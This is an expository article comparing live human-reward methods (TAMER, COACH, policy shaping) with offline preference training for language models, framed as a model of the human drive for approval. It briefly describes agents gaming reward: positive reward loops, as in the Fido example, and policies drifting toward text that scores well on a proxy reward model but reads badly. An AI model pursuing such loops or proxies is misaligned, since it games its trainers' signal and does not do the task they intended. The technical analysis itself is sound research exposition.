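# Training agents with live human reward as a model of the human drive for approval

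## Live human reward, preference training and the approval drive

Some learning agents improve at a task because a person, called the trainer, watches them act and rewards or punishes them. These positive and negative signals are human reward, and the reward is live if it changes the agent at once or nearly so. Chatbots learn from people differently. People compare finished answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the chatbot then trains to give answers that this model predicts people will prefer. Both methods push an agent towards whatever people approve of. Humans also often behave as if other people's approval were a reward, and one explanation is that this tendency is partly inborn. Either method might therefore serve as a working model of the human drive for approval, but they differ enough that one could fit much better than the other.

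### A dog with two buttons

Researchers at Brown University and elsewhere built a virtual dog that carried objects from room to room. According to Brown CS's *GeekWire Reviews James MacGlashan And Michael Littman's Work With Training Virtual Agents* (2016), people who were not programmers trained the dog. They had a green button for reward and a red one for punishment. In Washington State University's *Animal training techniques teach robots new tricks*, Bei Peng, one of the researchers, says the dog moved slowly at first and sped up as it received more feedback, so that the trainer could see where it was unsure and give clearer guidance.

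Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn from reward, has standard terms for this scene. The state is the dog's situation at a given moment, such as which room it is in and what it is carrying. Its actions are the things it can do next, such as going through a door. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. The reward is a number that arrives after an action. Here a green press might count as +1, a red press as −1 and silence as 0.

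In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) put a simulated dog in the middle of a screen while rats approached, one every two seconds, from twelve points along the edges. The dog ran towards one of the four sides, and if it picked the right side the rat fled. A policy only had to specify one of four actions for each of twelve states, but this still allowed 4¹², or nearly 17 million, policies, and the trainer had to steer the dog to one that was right in every state. The dog's actions did not affect where the next rat would come from, so it only had to learn which action would please the trainer now.

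The dog that carries objects is in a harder position, because each move changes what it can do afterwards. It has to weigh reward now against reward later, and the discount factor, written γ and set somewhere from 0 to 1, fixes the exchange rate. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, give the usual formula for what the agent tries to maximise, the discounted sum of rewards *G*, in which R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on:

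$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \gamma^3 R_4 + \dots$$

The first term is the reward for the action the agent is about to take. If γ is 0, all later terms vanish and the agent is myopic, meaning it seeks only the reward for its next action. As γ approaches 1, a reward far in the future counts almost as much as an immediate one.

How much this matters is easiest to see with a dog called Fido, whom Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, invented for the purpose. Fido's owner wants him to follow the path to the house and keep out of the garden, so he praises Fido on the path and scolds him among the flowers. Fido reaches the door. He could go in, or he could double back through the garden, put up with the scolding and collect the praise for walking the path all over again. Suppose the detour brings two scoldings worth −0.5 each and then four praises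 worth +0.5 each, a sequence that Ho and colleagues put to the participants in their experiments. Its discounted sum is

$$-0.5 - 0.5\gamma + 0.5\gamma^2 + 0.5\gamma^3 + 0.5\gamma^4 + 0.5\gamma^5$$

With γ at 0 the sum is −0.5, so Fido has no reason to enter the garden. The sum becomes positive at a γ just under 0.79. With γ at 0.9 it is about +0.44, so the sequence is better than doing nothing, and he can repeat it as often as he likes. A sequence like this, which keeps collecting praise without finishing the task, is a positive reward loop. A real dog owner would see no mistake in the owner's feedback. The loop appears because a far-sighted learner adds up signals that the owner meant as comments on single steps.

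Loftin and colleagues object to adding up a trainer's feedback. They see feedback as communication and think that treating it as a quantity to maximise loses information. If a trainer gives treats but never scolds, the dog can still learn something when no treat comes, but a learner that records silence as 0 misses it. The two best-known methods for learning from live human reward also differ from the far-sighted learner. TAMER, according to the summary from UT Austin, has a discount factor of 0. COACH, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, treats the trainer's signal as an estimate of how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour.

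### Offline preference training

In offline preference training, a model of people's judgements replaces the live human as the source of reward while the agent learns. The usual recipe for language models has three stages, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) takes OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as the canonical case. A pretrained language model only continues text, so developers first fine-tune it on examples of questions and answers until it answers what people ask. InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples.

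Then come the comparisons. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, a person reads both and picks the better, and the developers repeat this over many prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT). From these choices they fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would judge an output. It is typically the same language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and response into one number, the score *r*. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests between pairs. For two responses A and B it gives

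$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the gap between the scores is about 2.7 times as large. Over thousands of pairs, these corrections produce scores that fit people's choices as well as one number per response can.

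The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would have given the same 0.73. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes the reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device. Comparisons lack the zero point of the two-button dog's rewards, which let its trainer tell it that a single act was good or bad. When two answers are both awful, one still wins and gets the higher score.

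The choices are also an imperfect record of quality. People judge under instructions and time pressure, two reasonable annotators may disagree, and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A trainer with a green button can make the same mistake, but a reward model learns the mistake and keeps applying it to outputs that look similar.

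In the last stage the language model writes responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the score is only a proxy, a model that pursues it without limit drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers usually hold it back with a penalty, so that the quantity they maximise is

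$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the second term measures how far the current policy π has moved from the model at the start of this stage, and a larger β keeps it closer.

The standard vocabulary fits this case oddly. Lambert notes that the whole response usually counts as a single action and that the next prompt does not depend on it, which is also how things stood for the dog with the rats. Implementations set the discount factor to 1, which sounds as far-sighted as an agent can be. But the episode ends with the response, so there is no later reward to look forward to. The model gives full weight to how its opening words will affect the score at the end of the answer, and none at all to what the person might think three turns later. (Developers can treat a whole conversation as one longer episode, in which case this no longer holds.)

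"Offline" is also a matter of degree. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the starting point for most later preference training, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games without access to the game's score. A human overseer compared short segments of play, and the method aimed to use as few comparisons as possible. The segments came from the agent's own experience, as Poole and Lee note, and the reward model kept learning from new comparisons while the agent trained against it. People were therefore judging the agent's recent behaviour, and their judgements fed back into its training, which is partway to live reward. TAMER, which uses live reward, also fits a reward model to its trainer's signals. The methods differ in how long a judgement takes to reach the agent, and in whether the person is responding to the agent's current behaviour or to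 samples from an earlier version.

Preference training for language models began mostly offline and has since moved slightly toward live feedback. Lambert counts five rounds of preference training in the published account of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, and says that by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs drawn from the model being trained. Each new round lets the judges see more recent behaviour, but correction still comes a full round of training after the act, whereas the dog's trainer needed only a second or so.

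Human judgement has meanwhile become a smaller part of training. In Lambert's account, preference training is now one component alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking the answer (to a mathematics problem, for instance) rather than from anyone's opinion. DeepSeek's R1 got most of its reinforcement learning that way and used preference-based reward models only in a final stage that mixed the two kinds of reward. Several recent developers train separate specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and then distil them into one. The judges in the preference stage may not be human either. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists AI feedback and task verifiers as sources of preference labels, along with annotators and experts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also describes an alternative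 to the Bradley-Terry score, generative reward models that write a critique of a response before scoring it. It reports that training them worked only when it started from a model that already reasoned before answering.

A current chatbot is a less pure model of the human drive for approval than the InstructGPT recipe suggests. Its training rewards correct answers as well as approval, and some of that approval comes from AI models rather than people.

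### Approval as an end and as a means

An approval drive is a hypothesised innate tendency in humans to find being thought well of rewarding. "Innate" means that people find approval rewarding without first learning that it brings other benefits, just as they don't have to learn that food is good when they are hungry. The researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a specific version of this drive, which he calls Approval Reward.

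The hypothesis is easy to confuse with the undisputed claim that approval is useful. A waiter who smiles for tips and an employee who hopes for promotion both want others to think well of them, but they may want this only as a means to money or advancement. Someone who wants approval as an end would still want it if it brought nothing else.

Reinforcement learning gives a precise way to distinguish approval as an end from approval as a means. An agent assigns each state a value, which is the reward it expects next plus a discount factor γ times the value of the state that follows. If approval is an end, it is part of the reward. If it is only a means, states in which people approve are valuable because they tend to lead to other rewards, such as a tip. In principle, one can tell the cases apart by removing the tip, keeping the approval, and seeing whether the learner still works for approval.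 In practice, learned values fade slowly, so if a person keeps seeking approval for a while after it stops leading to other rewards, that is weak evidence of a drive.

A myopic agent therefore cannot want anything as a means. With γ at 0, the value of the next state drops out of the sum, leaving only the immediate reward. Where that reward is a trainer's signal, the agent can want approval, or at least the signal of it, only as an end. By contrast, for Fido with a γ of 0.9, the walk back through the garden is a means to praise.

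A learner can also use approval without wanting it. Ho and colleagues describe Eve, aged four, whose parents give her a sticker for using the toilet. They may expect her to do it again because she loves stickers and wants another, or because she knows stickers are given for a reason and will conclude that using the toilet is the right thing to do. In the second case, the sticker is evidence, and Eve acts because she wants to do things correctly. If she used the toilet again, that alone would not show which explanation was right.

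There is a similar gap between what training rewards and what the trained agent cares about, if it cares about anything. The dog with the rats learns a rule that links twelve points of approach to a direction of running. Human reward produced the rule, but the rule doesn't refer to the trainer or to praise, and the dog would chase rats just as well with no people present. A person with an approval drive has also learned many such rules, but she still cares what people think of her.

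Live human reward seems closer than preference training to the human drive for approval in some ways. It comes from a person who is present, it responds to the agent's own behaviour, and it can be blame as well as praise. A chatbot in its final stage of training instead receives a score from a reward model, which stands in for judgements people made earlier, often about other texts. But people also care about the opinion of those who are absent and will never find out what they did. Preference training may be closer in this respect, because the reward model scores the chatbot's text when nobody is watching.

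## How TAMER and COACH learn from a trainer's feedback

A trainer's button press reaches the agent as a single number, and before the agent can learn from it, a designer has to decide which action the number refers to and what it measures. TAMER and COACH use timing to match presses to actions in much the same way, but they interpret the number differently. In TAMER, +1 is a sample of the trainer's opinion of an action, and the agent learns to predict such opinions. In COACH, +1 means that the agent has just done better than it usually does, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action. The two interpretations hardly differ for a single press, but they do differ when the trainer's habits change during training, for instance when the trainer stops praising something the agent has already learned.

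### TAMER's model of the trainer

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2008) built the first version to play Tetris, in which the player stacks falling pieces to fill complete rows. Tetris suits live reward because the agent makes less than one decision a second, so the trainer has time to judge each placement before the next.

The agent describes a placement by its effect on the board. It keeps a list of numbers that summarise the board and works out how the placement changes each of them. Call these changes *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on. The agent multiplies each change by a weight and adds up the products, and the total is its prediction of the reward that the trainer would give for taking action *a* in state *s*:

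$$\hat{H}(s,a) = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots$$

When the trainer's actual reward *h* arrives, the agent corrects every weight in proportion to its error:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,\big(h - \hat{H}(s,a)\big)\,f_i$$

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. If the agent predicted 0.2 and the trainer gives 1, the error is 0.8, and the weights shift so that the same placement gets a higher prediction next time. Predictions for placements with similar effects on the board also rise, so the trainer need not comment on every possible position.

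To choose a move, the agent works out how each legal placement would change the board, predicts a reward for each, and picks the placement with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone classify this as supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples, rather than reinforcement learning proper. Here the labels are the trainer's rewards. The agent doesn't use the game's own score, so the trainer's rewards alone determine what counts as correct play.

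Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, found that an agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted human reward usually doesn't get stuck, even though it never deliberately tries anything else. A good trainer keeps punishing a bad action until its predicted reward drops below that of another action, which the agent then tries. But the agent may never find a good action that the trainer doesn't know about or can't judge, because the trainer has no reason to punish a decent action the agent already takes.

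Knox and Stone justify TAMER's discount factor of 0, which makes the agent consider only immediate reward, by assuming that the trainer has already considered each action's long-term consequences. A trainer who sees a Tetris piece cover a gap knows that the gap will cause trouble many pieces later, so she gives the placement a −1 now. If the agent also added up later rewards, it would count those consequences twice. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) compares human reward to an action value, the long-run worth of an action, and distinguishes it from the step-by-step payoffs of an ordinary reinforcement learning task.

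Other designers had already discounted future reward heavily without remarking on it. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that earlier systems that learned from people's rewards used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.99, whereas designers who program the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. Even the system with a factor of 0.99 discounted future reward steeply, because it took a step every 5 milliseconds. A reward one second away was 200 steps ahead and counted for only about 13% of its full value.

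Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) point out in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* that myopia makes more work for the trainer, who has to teach the agent what to do in each kind of situation, such as going left at a particular corner. A far-sighted agent could learn from praise for reaching the goal and work out the corners for itself.

### Crediting a late reward

Many tasks run too fast for the trainer to respond to each action before the next. In Mountain Car, the other task that Knox and Stone used in 2009, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to climb out. The agent chooses an action about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time the trainer has noticed a good move and pressed the key, the agent has made several more.

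TAMER divides the credit for a reward among recent steps, according to how likely it is that the trainer meant each one. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability density of the trainer's delay, so that the area under *f* between two times is the chance that the delay falls between them. If step *i* began *t*ᵢ seconds before the press and ended *t*ᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its credit is

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

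Knox and Stone always set *f* to 0 for delays under 0.2 seconds, on the grounds that people can't react faster than that. For Mountain Car they spread it evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Suppose each step lasts 0.15 seconds and the press arrives just as a step ends. That last step covers delays from 0 to 0.15 seconds, so it gets no credit. The step before it covers 0.15 to 0.30 seconds. Only 0.1 seconds of that falls within the 0.4-second range, so its credit is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The two steps before that lie wholly inside the range and get 0.375 each, which brings the total to 1.

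The agent then blends its descriptions of these steps in proportion to their credit, predicts a reward for the blend, and uses the difference between that prediction and the actual reward to correct the weights. A step with a credit of 0.375 contributes 1.5 times as much to the correction as a step with 0.25. The formula assumes that the trainer aimed her press at a single step. Knox and Stone acknowledge that this will sometimes be false but expect it to do little harm, because the credit is spread over several steps.

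A weighted sum of hand-picked features can't cope with raw images, so Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network that predicts human reward from the pictures on an Atari screen. They adjust the network to reduce the loss

$$\ell = w\,\big[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

for each recent step, where *w* is the same kind of integral as before. The network has to predict the full reward *h* for every step in the window, and *w* sets how much a wrong prediction costs. The window is long. Warnell and colleagues spread the delay evenly from 0.2 to 4 seconds, so one press trains the network on almost everything the agent did in the previous four seconds.

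Deep TAMER also stores these pairs of steps and rewards and keeps retraining on samples from the store, so it can learn from one press more than once. This makes good use of scarce feedback if the trainer's opinion of an action is fixed, as Warnell and colleagues assume. If her standards rise as the agent improves, the agent keeps learning from rewards that reflect her old standards.

Knox and Stone mention in a footnote to their 2012 paper that they no longer create learning samples for each reward. Instead, they create one sample for each time step, with a single label that combines all the rewards credited to that step. Knox, Stone and Breazeal used this version, with delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, to teach a wheeled robot called Nexi how to move around an object that the trainer carried. The worked example below shows why it matters how the method labels a step that drew no reward.

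### COACH and the meaning of praise

MacGlashan and colleagues started from a different picture of the trainer. In an experiment with a virtual dog, they found that people tended to praise a so-so step if it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and to punish the same step if it didn't. A signal like this doesn't express an opinion of the action alone. It compares the action with what the agent normally does, and reinforcement learning already had a quantity for that comparison, the advantage:

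$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

*Q* is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and follows its policy π afterwards. *V* is the sum it can expect if it follows π from the start.

Suppose a dog can cross a room in three ways, worth 1, 2 and 3 in the long run. If it nearly always takes the worst way, *V* is about 1, so the middle way has an advantage of +1 and the best way +2. Once the dog nearly always takes the best way, *V* is about 3, so the middle way has an advantage of −1 and the best way 0. A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage would praise the middle way at first and scold it later, and would stop praising the best way once the dog had adopted it. Human trainers do something like this, so a learner that treats feedback as a fixed rating of each action will misinterpret it.

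COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An actor-critic method has two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a program that tracks how much better or worse things went than expected and passes the result to the actor as a correction. On average this correction equals the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that if a trainer's feedback already estimates the advantage, the agent can do without the critic and apply the feedback *f* directly to the numbers θ that control its policy. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, write the rule in its simplest form, which comes to

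$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient, the last factor, is the direction in which to change θ to make the agent more likely to take action *a* in state *s*. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, and zero feedback leaves it unchanged.

For example, an agent might have two actions, each with a preference score, and choose each action with probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. If the scores start equal, each action has a probability of 0.5. With α = 0.5, a first +1 for one action raises its probability to about 0.62, and a second raises it to about 0.71. The steps get smaller because the gradient shrinks as the action becomes more probable, so further praise for an action the agent already strongly favors changes little.

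A TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's reward, so it can keep choosing actions it expects she would have rewarded after she has left. In COACH, the feedback adjusts the agent's policy directly, and the agent learns no model of the trainer's judgments. If the human approval drive involves anticipating how other people will judge an act, TAMER's reward predictor could represent that anticipation, while COACH has no equivalent component.

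### When COACH converges

The word "Convergent" in COACH's name refers to a result about policy gradients that MacGlashan and colleagues took from earlier work. The rule leads to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, under two conditions. The agent must encounter states and take actions in the proportions that its own policy dictates, and the trainer's feedback must on average equal *Q*(*s*,*a*) minus a quantity that may depend on the state but not on the action. Advantage meets the second condition because it is *Q*(*s*,*a*) minus *V*(*s*), and *Q*(*s*,*a*) meets it with nothing subtracted.

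The trainer can therefore be too kind without doing damage, as long as she is equally kind to every action in a given state. Suppose she adds the same undeserved bonus to both actions of the earlier agent, which chooses them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. When the agent takes the more probable action, the bonus raises that action's score in proportion to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. When the agent takes the other action, the bonus lowers the more probable action's score in proportion to 0.7. The first case happens 70% of the time and the second 30%, so the bonus changes the score on average by an amount proportional to 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

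Real trainers and agents meet these conditions only roughly. To give exact advantages, a trainer would have to know the agent's policy, but in practice she estimates it from what the agent does. Many interfaces also let her send only +1 or −1, which gives the sign of the advantage but not its size. Arumugam and colleagues depart from the theory by having their agent always take its most probable action, because trainers struggle to judge an agent that switches between actions at random. But the calculation about the kind trainer assumes that the agent sometimes takes the less probable action. If it never does, nothing offsets the bonus, and undeserved praise reinforces whatever the agent is already doing.

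COACH handles delay more simply than TAMER does. It assumes a fixed delay of *d* steps and applies feedback to the action from *d* steps ago. On a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, MacGlashan and colleagues set *d* to 6, or about 0.2 seconds. To let one press reach further back, the agent keeps an eligibility trace, a running total of the gradients of its past actions that decays at every step:

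$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The decay rate λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much history the feedback covers. For ordinary presses of +1 and −1, the TurtleBot's trace used a λ of 0.95, which halves an action's share of the credit in a little under half a second. A special +4 button used a λ of 0.9999, which takes nearly four minutes to halve it. Training each behaviour took under two minutes, so a +4 covered practically everything the robot had done in the session. TAMER has no equivalent, because it credits a reward only to the last few moments.

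Arumugam and colleagues store stretches of experience, each ending in a piece of feedback, and retrain on them as Deep TAMER does. The policy will have changed since the trainer gave the feedback, so they weight each stored action by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the time. The ratio corrects for how often the agent now takes the action, but it can't update the feedback itself, which judged the action relative to the old policy.

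An unrelated method, Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, has the same acronym. Its teacher indicates the direction in which to change an action instead of evaluating it. If a car is steering at 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the teacher signals "more", the program adds a fixed amount, say 0.1, and trains the policy to output 0.3 in that state. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to camera images. Both families have a version called Deep COACH. Corrective advice contains neither praise nor blame, so it has little bearing on approval.

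### When praise fades

A short calculation shows how TAMER and COACH differ, provided that silence is interpreted carefully. An agent takes the same action four times. The trainer gives it +1 the first two times, then says nothing because she now expects the agent to get it right. The agent also has a mediocre alternative, for which TAMER's estimate is 0.3. TAMER keeps a single estimate for each action, starting at 0, and moves it halfway towards each new reward. COACH starts with the two actions equally likely and also uses a learning rate of one half.

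| Feedback | TAMER's estimate, if silence counts as 0 | TAMER's estimate, if silence is skipped | Probability of the action under COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| +1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| silence | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| silence | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

If silence counts as a reward of 0, TAMER's estimate falls to 0.19 after the second silence, which is below 0.3, so the agent switches to the mediocre alternative. It drops a good habit because its trainer was satisfied and stayed silent. COACH multiplies the size of its step by the feedback, so feedback of 0 leaves the agent's behavior unchanged.

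Three published TAMER rules avoid the problem by skipping the update when the trainer gives no feedback. In 2008 Knox and Stone treated an action that drew no reward as an unlabelled sample, reasoning that the trainer might have left the agent to carry on with what it had learned. In 2009 they updated only on nonzero reward, since a silent trainer might be inattentive or content with the result. Deep TAMER adds new training samples only when feedback arrives. All three therefore match the table column in which the estimate stays at 0.75. The later version, with one label for each time step, is harder to classify because Knox and Stone don't specify in their footnote whether a step without any credited reward gets the label 0 or no label. If it gets 0, the agent is open to the failure in the table.

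Praise can also get weaker over time, and skipping zeros does not protect against that. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this on the TurtleBot. They used TAMER to train the robot to stay put when it saw a ball, pressing rapidly many times so that the rewards added up to a large total. They then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

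Positive feedback can lower TAMER's estimate for an action. Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 3 for staying and 2.5 for driving forward. The trainer then gives +1 for staying, meaning "yes, that's right". This is 2 less than TAMER predicted, so with a learning rate of one half, the estimate for staying drops to 2, below the estimate for driving forward. Under COACH, any positive feedback for staying makes staying more likely, however small the feedback is.

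Knox and Stone wrote in 2008 that a trainer's standards rise as the agent's performance improves, so they wanted learning algorithms that give more weight to recent rewards. That helps when the trainer has changed her mind about an action, but it makes matters worse when she holds the same opinion and expresses it less strongly, because the weak recent signal then overrides the strong old one. TAMER would be safe with a trainer who always gave the same reward for the same act. COACH is safer with one who lets praise taper off, but it ignores every 0, so it learns nothing from silence even when that silence reflects the trainer's opinion.

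### Other habits of feedback

COACH's guarantee applies to trainers who give advantages or something equivalent. Because nobody can know in advance which kind of trainer an agent will get, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines how COACH performs with other kinds of trainers. It considers three types of feedback. In reward feedback, the trainer gives the immediate reward for each step and leaves the agent to look ahead. In policy feedback, the trainer gives 1 if the action is what she would have done and 0 otherwise. The third type is advantage feedback, as MacGlashan and colleagues define it.

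The problem with reward feedback comes from the eligibility trace. If the trace doesn't decay, every action gets full credit for all the feedback that follows it, so the agent behaves as though the discount factor γ were 1, whatever its real value in the task. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a five-state task in which the agent starts in the middle. Going left gives a reward of 4 at once and 14 in total, while going right gives 10 at once and nothing more. Going left has a discounted return of 4 + 10γ, which exceeds 10 only if γ is above 0.6. With γ at 0.5, the agent should go right, but COACH goes left.

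The example is strongest when λ is 1. A smaller λ reduces the credit an action gets for later feedback, so with λ at 0.5 the first step to the left would get 4 + 5 = 9 and the agent would correctly go right. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that λ can discount the future in this way. They still object that COACH gives equal weight to updates at step 0 and step 10, whereas the quantity it should be maximising gives less weight to later steps.

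Their remedy is E-COACH, short for episodic COACH. It resets the trace at the start of each episode, drops λ, and multiplies the feedback at step *t* by γᵗ. If one collects the terms that belong to each action, the total change over an episode is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(f_{t+1} + \gamma f_{t+2} + \gamma^2 f_{t+3} + \dots\big)$$

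Each action's gradient now goes with the discounted sum of all the feedback that followed it, and under reward feedback this sum is an estimate of *Q*. The formula is the same as that of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and Shah and colleagues use known results about such methods to argue that E-COACH converges to a local optimum or a saddle point, a flat spot that isn't a peak. (The derivation treats the policy as constant during an episode, although E-COACH changes it at every step, so the match with REINFORCE is close only if the learning rate is small.)

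Discounting hardly matters under advantage feedback. After an action, the agent follows its policy, whose actions are on average neither better nor worse than the policy itself. The later advantages in the sum therefore average 0, leaving only the feedback for the action itself. A trainer who gives true advantages also can't create a positive reward loop, because the agent gains nothing on average by repeating it. Shah and colleagues list all three kinds of feedback in their abstract as cases where COACH can behave sub-optimally, but in the body of the paper they accept that it should converge under advantage feedback. Their criticism therefore applies to reward feedback and policy feedback.

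The argument against COACH is weak for policy feedback. Shah and colleagues state that COACH converges to a poor policy for the same reason as before, but if a session has a fixed length, the undiscounted total of the trainer's marks is highest when every mark is 1, which is what she wants. The problem arises when the session ends at a goal, because an agent that delays reaching it can collect more marks. E-COACH may have the same problem. The proof assumes that an agent that always acts correctly earns an endless series of marks, 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which fits a task that never ends. But if an agent is one step from a goal that ends the episode, entering the goal earns a single mark of 1. Stepping back and then forward repeatedly earns γ + γ³ + γ⁵ and so on, which is more than 1 if γ is above about 0.62. Shah and colleagues found that E-COACH performed well with all three kinds of feedback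 in a simulated grid world, so the problem may not arise often, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

TAMER's strengths and weaknesses are almost the reverse of COACH's. It learns well from policy feedback, because the best action always gets the higher rating and the agent has no reason to delay. It fails with reward feedback, which requires the agent to look ahead, because TAMER can't do that. In the five-state task, it would go right whatever the discount factor γ, which is the wrong choice whenever γ is above 0.6. How well it would learn from advantage feedback is uncertain. In principle, a learner that tracked the trainer's changing signals perfectly would do well, because the best action always has the highest advantage.

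The three ways across the room show where tracking can fail. TAMER may still have an estimate of +1 for the middle way from when it was an improvement. As the dog settles on the best way, the trainer's praise for that way shrinks towards 0, and TAMER's estimate for it eventually falls below +1. The dog then goes back to the middle way, and the trainer's scolding corrects the old estimate. The dog should eventually settle on the best way, with relapses. Shah and colleagues found that TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback in their simulation, although they note that MacGlashan and colleagues had reported better results.

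For a trainer who gives policy feedback, 0 means the action was wrong, while for Knox and Stone it means the trainer gave no judgment. A TAMER agent that skips zeros will therefore ignore every "wrong" from a trainer who gives policy feedback and learn only from her 1s. Experiments can test which kind of feedback people actually give. Shah and colleagues themselves cite behavioural evidence that trainers don't typically give reward feedback, the kind for which the case against COACH is clearest.

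### Feedback as a label

Griffith and colleagues proposed another reading of feedback in 2013, called policy shaping. As Arumugam and colleagues describe it, the agent treats feedback as a label that marks an action as right or wrong, and uses the labels as evidence about which policy the trainer has in mind. Suppose a trainer labels actions correctly 80% of the time and the agent starts with no idea whether an action is right. One "right" raises the chance that the action is right to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If the trainer then falls silent, the chance stays at 0.94. A weak "right" also counts as much as an emphatic one, so the TurtleBot's mishap couldn't happen. The method that Loftin and colleagues used for the dog and the rats belongs to the same family, but it also estimates how often a trainer gives explicit feedback, so silence can count as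 evidence too. Both methods assume that the labels don't depend on how the agent has been behaving. On this reading, a trainer who praises a clumsy attempt because it beats the one before has labelled a wrong action as right.

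## Experiments on how people give reward

TAMER assumes that trainers rate an action on its merits, COACH that they compare it with the agent's usual behaviour, and policy shaping that they mark it right or wrong. Researchers have tested these assumptions by giving people an agent to teach and recording the rewards they send. The agents are nearly always simulated, and some follow a script instead of learning, so that every trainer reacts to the same actions.

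### Sophie's Kitchen

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen could be in about 10,000 states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a reward of −1. The robot used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, with a discount factor of 0.75.

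Trainers dragged the mouse up to send a positive reward or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the robot kept working. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The learning algorithm ignored these clicks, which Thomaz and colleagues included only to find out what trainers meant. People trained the robot for as long as they thought necessary and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake-baking task it then completed alone. All but one taught the robot the task.

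The algorithm treated every reward as feedback on something that had already happened, but many trainers used rewards to show the robot what to do next. For 8 of the 18 trainers, fewer than half of the rewards attached to objects concerned the object the robot had last used, and in interviews many people said they had clicked on objects to steer the robot towards them. The clearest evidence was that 15 trainers gave positive rewards to the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. No useful step ends that way, so Thomaz and colleagues interpreted these rewards as requests to pick the object up.

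The interface encouraged this, because the instructions described clicking an object as a way of telling Sophie "this is what I'm talking about". Some trainers also said they never understood what the object rewards meant, and many stopped using them once they noticed no effect. A trainer with a single button has no way to point at an object and may not try. If she does try, the learner will credit her reward to whatever the agent was doing just before, which could be turning away from the bowl.

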